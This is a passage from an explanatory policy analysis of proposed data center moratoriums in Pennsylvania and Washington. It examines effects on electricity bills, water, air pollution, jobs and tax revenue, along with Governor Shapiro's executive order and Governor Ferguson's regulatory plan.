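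Some county utilities have gone further. The one at Malaga, for example, won't sell its surplus hydropower to data centers. It can sell that surplus to other buyers, and the income helps keep local rates low. If a data center bought the power at the local rate instead, other customers would in effect lose that income, even if the utility never had to build anything.

There isn't much evidence that data centers have already raised household rates in Washington. Quincy has had them for 20 years, and its county utility still has some of the lowest rates in the country. But those data centers arrived when cheap power was plentiful. Amazon's proposed campus in Walla Walla County might draw more power than all of Seattle uses on average.

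### When more demand lowers bills

The industry often argues that data centers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else, and the mechanism is real. A utility has to pay for its wires, substations and staff however much electricity it sells, so a new customer that pays toward those fixed costs leaves less for the others to cover.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it must charge an average of $100 per megawatt-hour. Data centers then buy another 2 million. If serving them costs $50 million, the average price falls to $87.50. If it costs $400 million, the average rises to about $117. The average stays at $100 if serving them costs $200 million, or $100 per extra megawatt-hour. New demand therefore raises the average price only when it costs more per megawatt-hour to serve than existing demand does.

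Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government lab, found evidence of the first effect in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025). From 2019 to 2024, after adjusting for inflation, average prices tended to fall in the states where demand grew the most and rise in states where it shrank. Other factors, including spending on the local grid, wildfires, and the cost of natural gas, explained much of the increase in prices around the country.

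This study is good evidence that data centers don't always raise bills, but it is weaker evidence about Pennsylvania now. It covers years only through 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025. It also compares states, while a PJM auction spreads the cost of new demand over the whole region. If data centers in Virginia raise the capacity price equally in Virginia and Pennsylvania, comparing the two states won't detect the increase.

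Data centers are likely to lower other customers' bills, by spreading fixed costs, where the utility has spare power and spare room on its lines and the data center pays for its own connection. Much of the country was like that before 2024. Data centers raise bills when supply is short, as it is in PJM, or when new power costs much more than existing power, as in Washington. Both effects can occur on the same bill. A Pennsylvania household might pay a little less for its local wires because of a nearby data center, and a lot more for capacity because of all the data centers in the region.

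### What could one state's moratorium change?

A Pennsylvania moratorium would have little effect on bills in the next few years. PJM's auctions have already fixed capacity prices through May 2029, and the December auction, if it goes ahead, will fix them through May 2030. If Muth's three-year moratorium became law in July 2027, it would have about one month left when a new auction price could first reach customers. The moratorium could still lower that price, because delayed projects would open later than PJM had forecast.

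A Pennsylvania moratorium might not be large enough to lower PJM's capacity price. PJM is 6,831 MW short, so removing one or two thousand megawatts from its forecast would shrink the shortage but probably leave the price at the cap. Developers had announced about 7,200 MW of data centers in Pennsylvania at the start of 2026. Presumably only some of that is in the forecast, so even stopping all of these projects might not be enough. Any project that moved to Ohio or Virginia would stay in the same market and raise the price just as much.

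Muth's bill would also halt new power plants that hyperscale data centers require. This would not affect other customers if a plant would have served only the data center, but stopping a plant that would also have sold power to the grid would make PJM's shortage worse.

The case for a moratorium is stronger if several PJM states act together, or if the stopped projects leave the region. A moratorium would also reduce the need for new lines within Pennsylvania, and a smaller shortage would have some value even if the price didn't change. A separate auction for data centers, which only PJM and FERC can create, would help more with bills because it would apply in all 13 states and put the cost on the companies that cause it.

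In Washington, a moratorium could protect customers more directly, since a utility that gains no large new customers doesn't have to buy power for them. But data centers in Oregon can still raise the price that a Washington utility pays in a dry year, because utilities across the Northwest trade power with one another. A utility could also give its customers much of the same protection without a moratorium by charging data centers the full cost of new supply and requiring enough money up front to cover the bill if they leave early.

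## What do data centers do to water, air, jobs and public revenue?

Data centers create few permanent jobs for the money invested, but they can pay a small town a great deal of property tax. Their water use ranges from very little to as much as a small city's, depending on the cooling system, and most of the air pollution they cause comes from power plants elsewhere. Both sides quote figures from real sources, but those figures often mean less than they seem to.

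### Can a data center use as much water as a city of 50,000?

Campaigners often say that a large data center can use as much water every day as a city of 50,000 people. The claim appears, for example, in Rogan's *The Data Center Resistance Is Coming To The State House* (2026), a set of scripts for people lobbying for statewide moratoriums.

A data center's water "use" can mean either the water it withdraws or the water it consumes. Withdrawal is everything it takes from a river, well or city main. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. A data center that withdraws 100 gallons might consume 75 through evaporation and send the other 25 to the sewer.

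An evaporative cooling system removes heat by evaporating water, as sweating does. A closed-loop system pumps the same liquid around sealed pipes, and fans or chillers pass the heat to the outside air. It needs little new water but uses more electricity in hot weather. Some developers call a system closed-loop when only the pipes inside the building are sealed and a cooling tower outside still evaporates water, so the label alone doesn't establish that a system uses little water.

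The claim could be true of a large data center cooled by evaporation alone. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. A data center running at 100 MW would therefore evaporate about 960,000 gallons a day. The average American uses about 80 gallons a day at home, so this equals the household use of 12,000 people. To match 50,000 people, the data center would need to run at about 420 MW.

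Axios' *Data centers to test limits of grid and growth* (2025) cites an environmental group's estimate that a hyperscale data center uses as much water as 12,000 people. Google's campus at The Dalles, Oregon, fits that estimate. City records show that it used 355 million gallons in 2021, which is about what 12,000 people use at home and more than a quarter of the city's water. The campus is a reasonable comparison for Quincy because it is also near the Columbia River on the dry side of the Cascades. Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, which uses more water than any of the company's others, consumed about 1 billion gallons in 2024, about as much as 34,000 people use.

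So 50,000 is near the top of the range for existing sites and well above typical. Amazon's campus in Walla Walla County could exceed it, because the full site might draw 1,200 MW. But a data center there could use outside air for cooling for much of the year.

The source of the water matters more than the total. A million gallons a day would be barely noticeable in the Columbia River but could drain a small aquifer, and WHYY reports that data centers have dried up household wells in some parts of the country. Evaporative systems also need the most water on the hottest days, when rivers are often low, so an annual total can understate the strain on supply at those times.

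Washington has studied these effects through its Data Center Workgroup, which Governor Ferguson set up in February 2025. Its 33 members came from state agencies, the Legislature, utilities, unions, environmental groups, the Yakama Nation and companies including Amazon and Microsoft. The workgroup's *Preliminary Report* (2025) found that a data center's direct water needs "can be substantial", depending on its size and cooling. One data center in Puyallup, for instance, cools with air except on warm days, when it uses water that it then reuses.

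The Workgroup recommended that data centers report their water use every year, including daily totals and peaks. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2026 that requires annual reports on water and power (Huangpu, 2026, *Where governor candidates Garrity and Shapiro stand on data centers*). These reports should help, since a 2021 study cited by Axios found that fewer than a third of data centers tracked their water consumption.

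A data center that uses no cooling water can still affect rivers through its electricity use. The Workgroup warned that more demand for hydropower at critical times probably works against tribal and state efforts to restore fisheries.

### Diesel generators, gas turbines and noise

Data centers regularly run their backup diesel generators to test them. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this often takes 10 to 20 hours a year. Virginia's data center generators emitted about 7% of what their permits allowed in 2023, and past emissions at some Quincy sites were 3% to 12% of the permitted amounts.

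A long outage would be much worse. A data center could reach its annual limit within days, and if every generator in Northern Virginia did so, they would emit more than half as much nitrogen oxides as all sources in the region, including data centers, now emit in a year. Under PJM's plan, data centers would lose power before other customers, so many could switch to diesel at once. States could reduce this risk by requiring newer engines, which pollute less than most of those in Northern Virginia.

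On-site gas turbines are a bigger concern if they run every day. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports that turbines at one site created a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines. It cites an August 2026 Global Energy Monitor report that US gas power proposals tied to data centers had nearly doubled in six months. The finding from one site doesn't show how much a permanent plant with good pollution controls would pollute. Developers in Pennsylvania are already converting a former coal plant at Homer City to supply data centers.

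Noise comes from the cooling fans as well as the generators. Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The proposed Pennhurst data center would be 420 feet from a veterans' home. Someone four times as far away, at 1,680 feet, would hear it about 12 decibels more quietly, or a bit less than half as loud. Low-frequency hum passes through walls easily, and the usual decibel scale gives it little weight, so a data center can meet a noise limit and still keep people awake.

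### Who lives near Washington's data centers

Front and Centered, the environmental justice group that helped lead the December rally in Olympia, studied who is exposed to these problems. Its July 2026 report compared the locations of 81 data centers with a state map that scores each census tract from 1 to 10 on pollution and vulnerability. Inside Climate News reports that nearly half were in tracts scoring 7 or higher, and over half in the tracts with the highest proportions of people of color.

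The map ranks tracts for pollution and vulnerability in ten equal groups, so about 40% of all tracts score 7 or higher. Nearly half of the data centers are in those tracts, which isn't much more than 40%, so this result is fairly weak. The result for race may be stronger, but dozens of the data centers are in Grant County, where 45% of residents are Hispanic, so a few tracts could account for much of it.

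The comparison shows that many data centers are in places where people already face other hazards, which was Front and Centered's main argument for a pause. It does not show that data centers made anyone ill.

### Where the forecast of 1,300 deaths comes from

Rogan's scripts also include one of the campaign's most repeated claims, that air pollution from powering data centers could cost $20 billion in public health by 2028 and contribute to 1,300 premature deaths. The figures come from Han and colleagues, who calculated them roughly like this:

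1. They took a national forecast of data center electricity use in 2028.
2. They divided it among 14 grid regions. If data centers used 5% of a region's electricity, they were responsible for 5% of the pollution from its power plants.
3. They added diesel generators, assuming emissions at 10% of permitted levels.
4. They put the totals into COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency. It estimates where pollution drifts and how much illness and death it causes, and then puts a dollar value on the harm.

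| Scenario | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Deaths per year | Health cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 176 | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 | $11.7 billion |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

Campaigners are quoting the high-growth scenario. With low growth, both figures are a little over half as large. Rogan's scripts also mention 600,000 "asthma cases", but Han and colleagues estimated cases of asthma symptoms, not people developing asthma.

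Power plants account for 92% of the cost in the high-growth scenario. The model's projections of their pollution rely on regulations in force in May 2018, so the estimate could be too high if plants have become cleaner than expected, or too low if coal plants stay open longer to serve data centers.

The second step is a fair way to divide up the pollution that power plants emit, but it doesn't measure how much one more data center adds. For example, Washington's average electricity is mostly hydropower, but the extra power for a new data center might come from gas. Han and colleagues caution against using their results to support or oppose any specific project.

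A later estimate is similar in size. In a working paper covered by Fortune (2026), the economist Nicholas Muller estimated the damage from about 2,800 operating data centers at about $25 billion. Muller counted greenhouse gases as well as air pollution, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

If COBRA is roughly right, data centers contributed to several hundred deaths in 2023, and the number could be one and a half to three times as high in 2028. Even the high-growth figure is only 3.5% of the health cost of burning fuel in US power plants, factories and buildings. Much of the harm occurs far from the data centers. Some of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply power to Virginia.

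### How 129,600 jobs become 8,300

The industry says data centers supported 129,600 jobs in Pennsylvania in 2024. The number comes from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, commissioned. It has three parts:

- 29,640 people work directly in the industry.
- 51,550 jobs come from the industry's everyday purchases and from household spending by its workers and suppliers' workers.
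- 48,410 jobs come from spending on new buildings and equipment.

PwC estimated the second and third parts with an input-output model, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others. Suppose a data center pays $10 million to Pennsylvania contractors, and each dollar spent in the state leads to another 40 cents of spending there. The second round adds $4 million, the third $1.6 million, and so on, for a total of about $16.7 million. If businesses have one worker for every $200,000 in sales, the estimate is about 83 jobs.

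This is a standard method, but it doesn't account for what those workers would otherwise have done. If an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data center, the new job counts as supported, even though total employment hasn't changed. PwC says its results show activity that the industry supports, "not activity newly created".

The total number of jobs linked to data centers in Pennsylvania rose by 18,080 from 2023 to 2024. Capital spending on construction and equipment accounted for 17,920 of that increase, while direct jobs fell by 950.

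Most of the 29,640 direct jobs PwC counted are not at the kind of data center people are protesting. PwC included companies' own server rooms and some staff at other technology firms. Axios reports a Census Bureau count of 13,452 data center jobs in early 2024, less than half as many. The state had only about 182 MW of commercial data centers at the start of 2026, so there would be more than 160 workers per megawatt if all of PwC's direct jobs were there.

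The proposed data centers would need far fewer workers. The Pittsburgh Technology Council forecasts nearly 8,300 permanent operations jobs by 2036, when Pennsylvania would have more than 7,196 MW of new capacity. That is a little over one worker per megawatt. The forecast also includes more than 8,500 construction positions over the decade and nearly 19,400 jobs elsewhere in the economy.

Companies' own promises support the same conclusion. The table uses figures from *The Case for Data Centers* by the PA Chamber, the state's main business group.

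| Investment in Pennsylvania | Permanent jobs promised | Investment per job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, $20 billion | 1,250 | $16 million |
| Blackstone/QTS, $25 billion | 3,000 | $8 million |
| CoreWeave, $6 billion | 175 | $34 million |

Together these come to one job for every $11.5 million, which is close to the campaign's claim, in Rogan's scripts, of one for every $13 million.

The effect also depends on location. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) found that rural economies barely benefited. One likely reason is that cities already have the specialized contractors a data center needs, while rural counties have to bring them in. Quincy, with 8,500 people, has done better than most small towns. The Workgroup credits data centers with about 900 direct jobs there, though it took two decades and dozens of data centers to reach that number.

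The industry's strongest argument on jobs is construction work. Nearly 10,000 Washington construction workers were unemployed at the start of 2025, according to unions on the Workgroup, so new projects there would probably employ some people who had no other work. Some of them would miss out on jobs under a three-year moratorium. But the construction jobs at a campus end when it is finished, and most of the economic benefit comes during construction, according to a Virginia report cited by Axios.

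### What Quincy gained in property tax

Quincy is the best example of what data centers can do for a town. The Workgroup found that Grant County's ten largest taxpayers paid $4.2 million in property tax in 2006 and $54.3 million in 2025. Seven of the ten are now data centers, six of them in Quincy. (GeekWire presents the $54 million as annual property taxes in general, but it covers only those ten taxpayers.)

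Quincy's own property tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of property value to $0.88. On a $300,000 house, that cuts the yearly tax from $936 to $263. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because Washington limits how fast a city's total property tax can grow, so rates fall when property values rise. The town has built a fire station and a city hall, and about 80% of its streets now have sidewalks, up from 5%. The area also has a new high school and hospital.

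A Pennsylvania town would probably gain less tax revenue from a data center than a Washington town would from an identical one. Washington taxes a company's equipment as well as its land and buildings, while Pennsylvania's local property tax doesn't cover servers, which can be most of the cost of an AI data center. Some Pennsylvania sites are also in zones that offer tax breaks.

### What the states give up in sales tax

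Both states exempt data centers from sales tax on much of their equipment, so a town can gain while the state loses revenue. Huangpu reports that Pennsylvania lawmakers allowed unlimited refunds in 2021, and that Shapiro's latest budget projects they will cost a total of $2 billion by 2031. At the state's 6% rate, refunds of that size would mean about $33 billion in equipment purchases, which is plausible if a few of the largest campuses open.

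The projection could still be very inaccurate. According to Spotlight PA (2025), the previous governor forecast in 2022 that the exemption would cost nearly $75 million in the 2025–26 budget year, but the state later cut the estimate because the exemption was used less than expected in its early years. Companies don't have to disclose their spending, so the public can't tell how much Pennsylvania has lost so far.

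The Workgroup found that data centers and their tenants in Washington reported saving $584 million from 2012 through 2023, including $118 million in 2023. Front and Centered's report puts savings in 2025 at almost $200 million. Annual savings seem to have grown by about two-thirds in two years.

That $200 million is hard to reconcile with the state's own estimates. Sundberg reports that ending the exemption on replacement equipment saves the state about $50 million a year and that ending the last exemption would save $25 million. (*Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) gives $60 million for replacement equipment.) Local sales tax, which companies also avoid but which isn't state revenue, may explain part of the gap, probably about a quarter of the $200 million. The rest of the gap is unexplained. The governor's office didn't answer Sundberg's question about it.

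A state loses this money only if the data center would have come without the exemption. The Workgroup cites audits in Virginia and Georgia that concluded up to 90% of the investment there depended on tax incentives. Amazon's recent choices suggest the share may be lower in Washington now. Its West Richland site is in Benton County, one of six counties the Workgroup listed as excluded from the exemptions. Amazon hasn't applied to build there yet, but it evidently thinks the site is worth a lot of money even without the tax break.

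The state's auditors found little benefit from the newer exemption for three urban counties. *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) estimates that companies saved $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026. The companies reported adding 53 family-wage jobs, or one for every $800,000 saved, and supporting nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. Nobody used the exemption to build a new data center, and the auditors recommended letting it expire. The owner of the Puyallup data center, however, credits the exemption with filling a vacant building, which the auditors would count as refurbishment.

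Action Network's petition *Washington Legislature* makes a harsher claim about the exemptions as a whole, saying that $584 million created just 260 jobs, at up to $205,000 per job. Those figures are inconsistent, because $584 million divided by 260 is more than $2 million. The job count also looks too low next to the Workgroup's figure of 900 for Quincy alone, although some of those jobs may not have depended on the exemption. With 900 jobs, the cost would be about $650,000 per job over the 12 years.

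The industry replies that data centers generated $1.9 billion in state and local taxes in Pennsylvania in 2024. This estimate also comes from PwC's model, and it includes taxes paid by suppliers and by households that earn money from the industry. The Workgroup gives a similar figure for Washington, $1.8 billion in 2023, which MRSC repeats as a Workgroup finding. But the Workgroup took it from an earlier PwC study for the same trade group, so it isn't an independent check.

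### Which problems need a statewide remedy?

Noise, diesel exhaust and pressure on a local water supply depend mostly on where a data center is and how the company builds it. A campus beside a large river and half a mile from the nearest house may cause few of these problems. Local zoning and state permits can deal with much of the harm one site at a time, though several individually acceptable sites can still cause problems together if they are close to each other.

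Pollution from power plants and the strain on Washington's hydropower depend mainly on how much electricity all the data centers use, so moving a campus from one county to the next changes little. The cost of a sales tax exemption grows with every server a company buys. A township can't control any of these problems, so addressing them requires action by the state, or by several states together.

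A legislature can take that action without a moratorium, by repealing a tax exemption or requiring cleaner power while construction continues. If a Pennsylvania moratorium sent a project to Ohio, pollution from the gas plant supplying it could still blow into Pennsylvania.

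## What have the two governors offered instead?

Both governors have chosen to regulate data centers instead of pausing them. Shapiro acted by executive order, so his rules are already in force, but a developer can refuse most of them if it accepts a longer wait for permits. Ferguson's plan would bind every large data center in Washington, but the legislature would first have to pass most of it into law.

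### Shapiro's path from fast permits to an executive order

In 2025, Shapiro treated data centers mainly as investment to attract. He welcomed Amazon's $20 billion plan that June. Developers could also seek a place in the PA Permit Fast Track Program, which he created in 2024 to speed up state permits for large projects.

On February 3, 2026, he announced the GRID standards, which cover energy costs, openness with the public, local jobs and the environment. At first, developers who agreed to them could get fast-tracked permits, WHYY reports. The administration published the detailed standards on May 27, and they were still voluntary, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). In a letter to the governor, Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA (2026) allege that a member of his cabinet emailed Amazon on the morning of the February announcement, telling the company not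 to worry because the standards would be voluntary.

The state House passed the standards as legislation, but the Senate never voted on them. Power Magazine reported that Shapiro said he had to act alone because the Senate majority leader had no intention of regulating data centers. On August 18, during his reelection campaign, Shapiro signed Executive Order 2026-05. He accused some developers of "predatory" behavior and removed every data center from the Fast Track program.

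### What a developer has to sign

The order applies to data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. A project that size usually needs several permits from the state's Department of Environmental Protection, for example for its backup generators and for stormwater during construction. Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) sets out this process for developers who accept the GRID standards:

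1. The developer describes the project to the department and gives notice that it intends to comply.
2. It meets with the department, lists the permits it will need, and says when it expects local approval.
3. It signs a consent order and agreement, a binding commitment to follow the standards, with penalties for breaking it.
4. The department reviews each permit application as it comes in, even if local officials are still considering the project.
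5. Once the developer shows that it has all its local approvals, the department can issue permits one at a time. It writes the GRID standards into them as conditions, as far as the law allows.

### What happens to a developer that refuses

Accounts of the order disagree about whether developers have a choice. Columbia Gorge News (2026) calls the standards legally binding, and Ballard Spahr calls them mandatory. Despite its title, Fox Rothschild's *Pennsylvania Imposes Mandatory Guidelines on Data Center Development* explains that developers who don't sign must wait until they meet certain conditions. The announcement from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply with Strict* (2026), first says the department will review applications only from developers who commit to the standards, but later describes how the department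 will review the others.

Under the order, a developer can refuse to sign and still get its permits, but more slowly. The department can't start its review until the developer has every local approval and any authorization it needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater. The department can't issue any of the permits until it has reviewed all of them. The developer also loses the state's guarantees of a timely decision.

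Suppose local approval takes 12 months and the state's review takes nine. A developer that signs can go through both reviews at once and might have its permits soon after month 12. A developer that refuses would wait until about month 21, and couldn't start clearing land under one permit while waiting for another.

(One of these conditions may be circular. The department itself issues many wastewater permits, so read literally, the order forbids it to review an application for such a permit until the developer already has the permit. Presumably it would just review that one first.)

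A nine-month delay matters a great deal to a company racing to build AI capacity, but less to a speculator who has no tenant or power supply yet. Shapiro said speculators were the ones scaring communities, so the delay alone is a fairly weak tool against the developers he most wants to stop.

The sales tax exemption may be more persuasive. The order tells the Department of Revenue to require new applicants to meet the GRID standards. At Pennsylvania's 6% rate, the exemption on $5 billion of servers is worth $300 million. Few large companies would give that up, so in practice the standards are probably close to mandatory for them. A developer might sue, arguing that a governor can't add conditions to an exemption the legislature created. The 14 data center locations that already had exemption certificates in August appear to keep them on the old terms.

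### Does a town now have a veto?

Under the order, the department can't issue a permit to anyone, whether or not they signed, until the project has its local approvals. Columbia Gorge News overstated this when it reported that the order gives communities veto power over projects. The order doesn't give a township any new grounds for refusing. Pennsylvania municipalities with zoning must still allow data centers somewhere, and a court can still overturn a refusal.

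The order mainly changes the timing. Under the new process, the state couldn't have issued construction permits for Project Hazelnut without Hazle Township's approval.

The order also requires developers to show that a project is consistent with the local comprehensive plan, which normally guides zoning decisions but isn't binding. This could add a hurdle where the plan calls for farmland or housing. It's less clear whether the department would accept a default approval, like the one Danko claims to have won in Muncy Township. The order requires proof of "all local or municipal approvals" but doesn't specify whether an approval counts if the township never voted on it.

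### Who pays for the power, and how clean it must be

The best-known energy terms are in the GRID standards, not the order itself. WHYY reports that the standards require data centers to "bring their own power" and get 32% of it from renewable sources by 2035. These terms apply only to developers that sign an agreement, and a developer that refuses forgoes the tax exemption.

Shapiro's examples of qualifying sources included advanced nuclear power and battery storage, so "clean" is a better description than "renewable". Bringing power doesn't seem to mean disconnecting from the grid, as WHYY suggests. The governor's office describes the requirement as paying the full cost of new generation and power lines, and the order includes a plan for grid-connected data centers when power runs short.

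Under a 32% requirement, a campus running at 300 MW in 2035 could still get 204 MW from gas and other fossil fuels. The requirement is stricter than the one in the House bill Senator Muth criticized, but it would do little to reassure people worried about new gas plants and fracking.

The order is weaker on protecting other customers. Shapiro can't give orders to the Public Utility Commission, the independent body that regulates utilities, so he directed his special counsel for energy affordability to "advocate" there for new rules. Under those rules:

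- Utilities would cut off data centers before other customers in a shortage, unless the data center had secured new capacity for its entire demand.
- Data centers would pay Pennsylvania's share of PJM's planned "backstop" purchase. Other customers wouldn't have to pay even if a data center went bankrupt.
- Data centers would pay all the connection costs that the commission regulates.

The commission's chairman, Steve DeFrank, praised the order, so the commission may well adopt something similar. Until it does, customers depend on the agreements that individual developers sign. In *What People Are Saying About Governor Shapiro's Executive Order*, published by the governor's office, Manish Bapna of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which supports the order, fairly describes it as "strongly encouraging" data centers to pay for their power. The order also can't change how PJM's capacity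 auction sets prices, which is the main way data centers raise bills in Pennsylvania.

### Secrecy and reporting

State agencies under the governor may no longer use nondisclosure agreements for data center projects. The order doesn't cover township or county officials, who often hear about a project first, and it doesn't address agreements the agencies have already signed.

The department must also publish a map of proposed data centers and their permits. A 2026 law requires annual reports on energy and water use. The first are due by July 1, 2027, and must give monthly totals and the highest water use on any one day. The order also calls for the department to consider whether its rules on backup generators adequately account for many generators running at once, but it doesn't tighten those rules.

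### What campaigners and the industry objected to

In a letter for the Better Path Coalition, Feridun asked Shapiro dozens of questions, including whether the GRID standards were still voluntary and whether municipalities now have a right to refuse data centers. Based on the order's text, the standards are still voluntary for developers willing to accept delay and pay sales tax. Municipalities do not have a right to refuse data centers.

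In their letter, the two groups also questioned the order's design. Because the state can finish its review before a township votes, it could issue permits right after the vote, and neighbors might have to appeal both decisions at once. They also called the annual report "damage-done" reporting. If a data center dried up a household's well on January 1, the report covering that year wouldn't be due for 18 months. The groups wanted real-time reporting of emissions, and asked why the governor wouldn't stop municipal officials from signing nondisclosure agreements.

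They also asked how Shapiro could call his policy the strictest in the country when New York's governor had imposed a statewide moratorium. His claim is hard to defend, at least on construction. At the signing, a reporter had asked Shapiro about a moratorium, and he said he preferred his own approach.

Feridun said at the October rally that the order falls far short, partly because she has a different goal. The order sets conditions for approving data centers, while she thinks nobody knows enough about their effects to approve them. But the order also lets developers choose whether to comply, which is a weakness even by Shapiro's standards, since he wants them all to do so.

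The industry thinks the order goes too far. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told WHYY that the state shouldn't change the rules "midstream" for verified projects with investment under way. His objection is partly fair. The new process covers only applications filed after August 18, but companies often seek permits for a large campus in phases. A developer that already has permits for its first building must now sign the agreement or accept a slower review for its second. Construction unions, which want the work, support the GRID standards.

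### House Bill 2515, and how it failed

In Washington, Representative Beth Doglio, a Democrat from Olympia, tried to regulate data centers by law in January 2026. Her House Bill 2515 covered those with a contracted demand of at least 20 MW. Shewmake (2026), in *E2SHB 2515*, set out the version that came from the Senate's energy committee. Its main requirements were:

- **Costs.** Utilities would charge large data centers at least the full cost of serving them, under contracts of ten years or more with collateral and exit fees.
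- **Peak demand.** A data center would take part in a program to cut at least 2% of its contracted demand when asked, or pay for equal cuts by other customers. It couldn't run more diesel generators to do so.
- **Clean power.** New data centers would get 80% of their power from new clean sources starting in 2030, and all of it from clean sources starting in 2045.
- **Disclosure.** Owners would have to show that they had enough water before they applied for permits. They would then report each year on water, energy, refrigerants and air pollution.

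The exit fee deals with the risk that a data center closes early. Suppose a utility spends $60 million on equipment for one and plans to recover $6 million a year for ten years. If the company leaves after three years, it would owe at least the remaining $42 million, which other customers might otherwise have to pay. But the bill let a utility leave out a contract term such as this one if it explained in writing why the term wouldn't protect customers.

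The same version contained a new sales tax exemption for up to one data center a year until mid-2030. Even so, Action Network's petition for the bill called it "a strong start" but said it didn't go nearly far enough.

The bill had already lost its fee of half a cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used, which would have raised over $30 million a year. A data center running at 100 MW would have paid about $4.4 million a year. Representative Mary Dye, the Republican who proposed removing the fee, argued that it would drive investment away from communities with few other opportunities, the Missoula Current reported. The House passed the bill 51 to 41 on February 14, and the Senate's energy committee approved it 7 to 2 ten days later, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2515* (2026).

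Technology companies lobbied hard against it. In Axios' *Washington state lawmakers take on data center costs* (2026), Diorio said it would make Washington an outlier, and that data centers "cannot turn off" because they handle health records and 911 calls. That is a good argument against shutting down a whole data center, but a weak one against the Senate committee's version, which would have required a 100 MW data center to cut only 2 MW or pay someone else to do so.

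The bill then reached the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means. Senator Manka Dhingra, a Democrat, had prepared a rewrite that no longer required data centers to develop their own renewable power. The committee had the bill on its agenda on March 2, the day of a procedural deadline, but never voted on it, according to Washington State Standard's *It's lights out for Washington legislature's effort to regulate data centers* (2026). Doglio blamed the companies, saying their commitment "evaporates" when a state asks them to be accountable for their promises.

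Two narrower bills did pass. Senate Bill 5982 clarifies that data centers and other large customers must meet the same clean energy deadlines as utilities, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Utilities must be carbon neutral by 2030 and use only renewable or non-emitting power by 2045. The other bill ended the sales tax exemption for replacing or refurbishing server equipment, effective July 1. *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (Plautz, 2026) reports that Ferguson signed it in the spring.

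### What Ferguson announced on November 30

Ferguson presented his plan in Seattle with Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt, who will sponsor the legislation. He wants Washington to have the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country, according to Washington Governor's Office's *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (2026). Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*, lists the main proposals:

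- End the state's last sales tax exemption for data centers, which covers new ones.
- Make developers pay for the power they use, without raising costs for existing customers.
- Set strict water standards and require data centers to contribute to the state's clean energy goals.
- Make operators publish their water and energy use.
- Ban state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers.

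The ban on secrecy would go further than Shapiro's because it would cover local agencies, such as the port that Amazon dealt with in Walla Walla County.

The rest is hard to judge without a bill. Sundberg reported on December 4 that the sponsors hadn't finalized one and that the ideas under discussion resembled House Bill 2515. Doglio told Santos that the new bill would go further than the old one, especially on reporting. She and Hunt haven't said whether the new bill will keep the ten-year contracts or the 80% clean power requirement, and those details would largely determine how much it protects customers.

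The Data Center Coalition argues that ending the tax exemption could cost Washington investments that employ tens of thousands of construction workers. Amazon's West Richland purchase, in a county without the exemption, is some evidence against this. Senator Drew MacEwen, a Republican, called the plan a "neon sign" telling businesses they aren't welcome, and said data centers weren't the cause of the state's soaring utility bills.

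### Why the coalition still wants a pause

The Washington Data Center Moratorium Coalition called Ferguson's proposals long overdue but said they fall "far short" of its demands. Lauren Redfield, president of Washington AI Resistance, wants a pause long enough for the state to consider the many costs to communities rather than treat the industry's growth as inevitable.

The coalition sees regulation and a moratorium as compatible. Front and Centered, one of its leading members, helped sponsor the event where Ferguson announced his plan. The group's political manager, Guillermo Rogel, wants stronger rules alongside a moratorium.

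The most practical argument for doing both is that rules are harder to impose on existing data centers. Baker, of the clean power group NW Energy Coalition, made this point to Government Technology after House Bill 2515 stalled. The bill partly supports this. Its clean power requirement would have covered only data centers that opened or expanded after July 1, 2026. Its cost rules would have applied to older ones too, but those data centers could often have kept existing contracts until they expired. A company that expects a similar law in 2027 therefore has a reason to sign a long contract now.

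The argument is weaker for Amazon's Walla Walla campus because its first phase isn't due to open until 2029. If the Legislature passes strong rules on electricity costs by April 2027, they could be in force well before then, with or without a moratorium. Land use is different because the county could approve the buildings much sooner. A moratorium would be more useful if the Legislature failed to pass a bill again.

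### What binds a developer today, and what could a later governor undo?

The table compares Shapiro's order, which is in force, with Ferguson's plan, which isn't.

| | Pennsylvania: the order today | Washington: the plan, if it becomes law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and grid costs | Binds developers who sign | Would bind all large data centers |
| Clean power | 32% by 2035 for developers who sign | No new figure announced |
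| Nondisclosure agreements | Banned for state agencies | Banned for state and local agencies |
| Sales tax exemption | New applicants must meet the GRID standards | Ends for new data centers |
| How it could be undone | A governor can rescind it | The Legislature would have to repeal it |

A developer starting a 300 MW campus in Pennsylvania today can't get a state environmental permit without local approval, and must either meet the GRID standards or accept a slower review. In Washington, the same developer would be subject to the state's clean energy deadlines and any local moratorium, but Ferguson's plan currently adds no requirements.

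Pennsylvania would need a new law to impose the GRID standards on developers who refuse them, to end the sales tax exemption, or to stop local officials from signing nondisclosure agreements. The House passed bills to put the standards into law, but the bills lapsed when the session ended in November. Ferguson needs a law for nearly everything he proposed. He could probably ban nondisclosure agreements at state agencies without one, as Shapiro did, but not at ports and counties.

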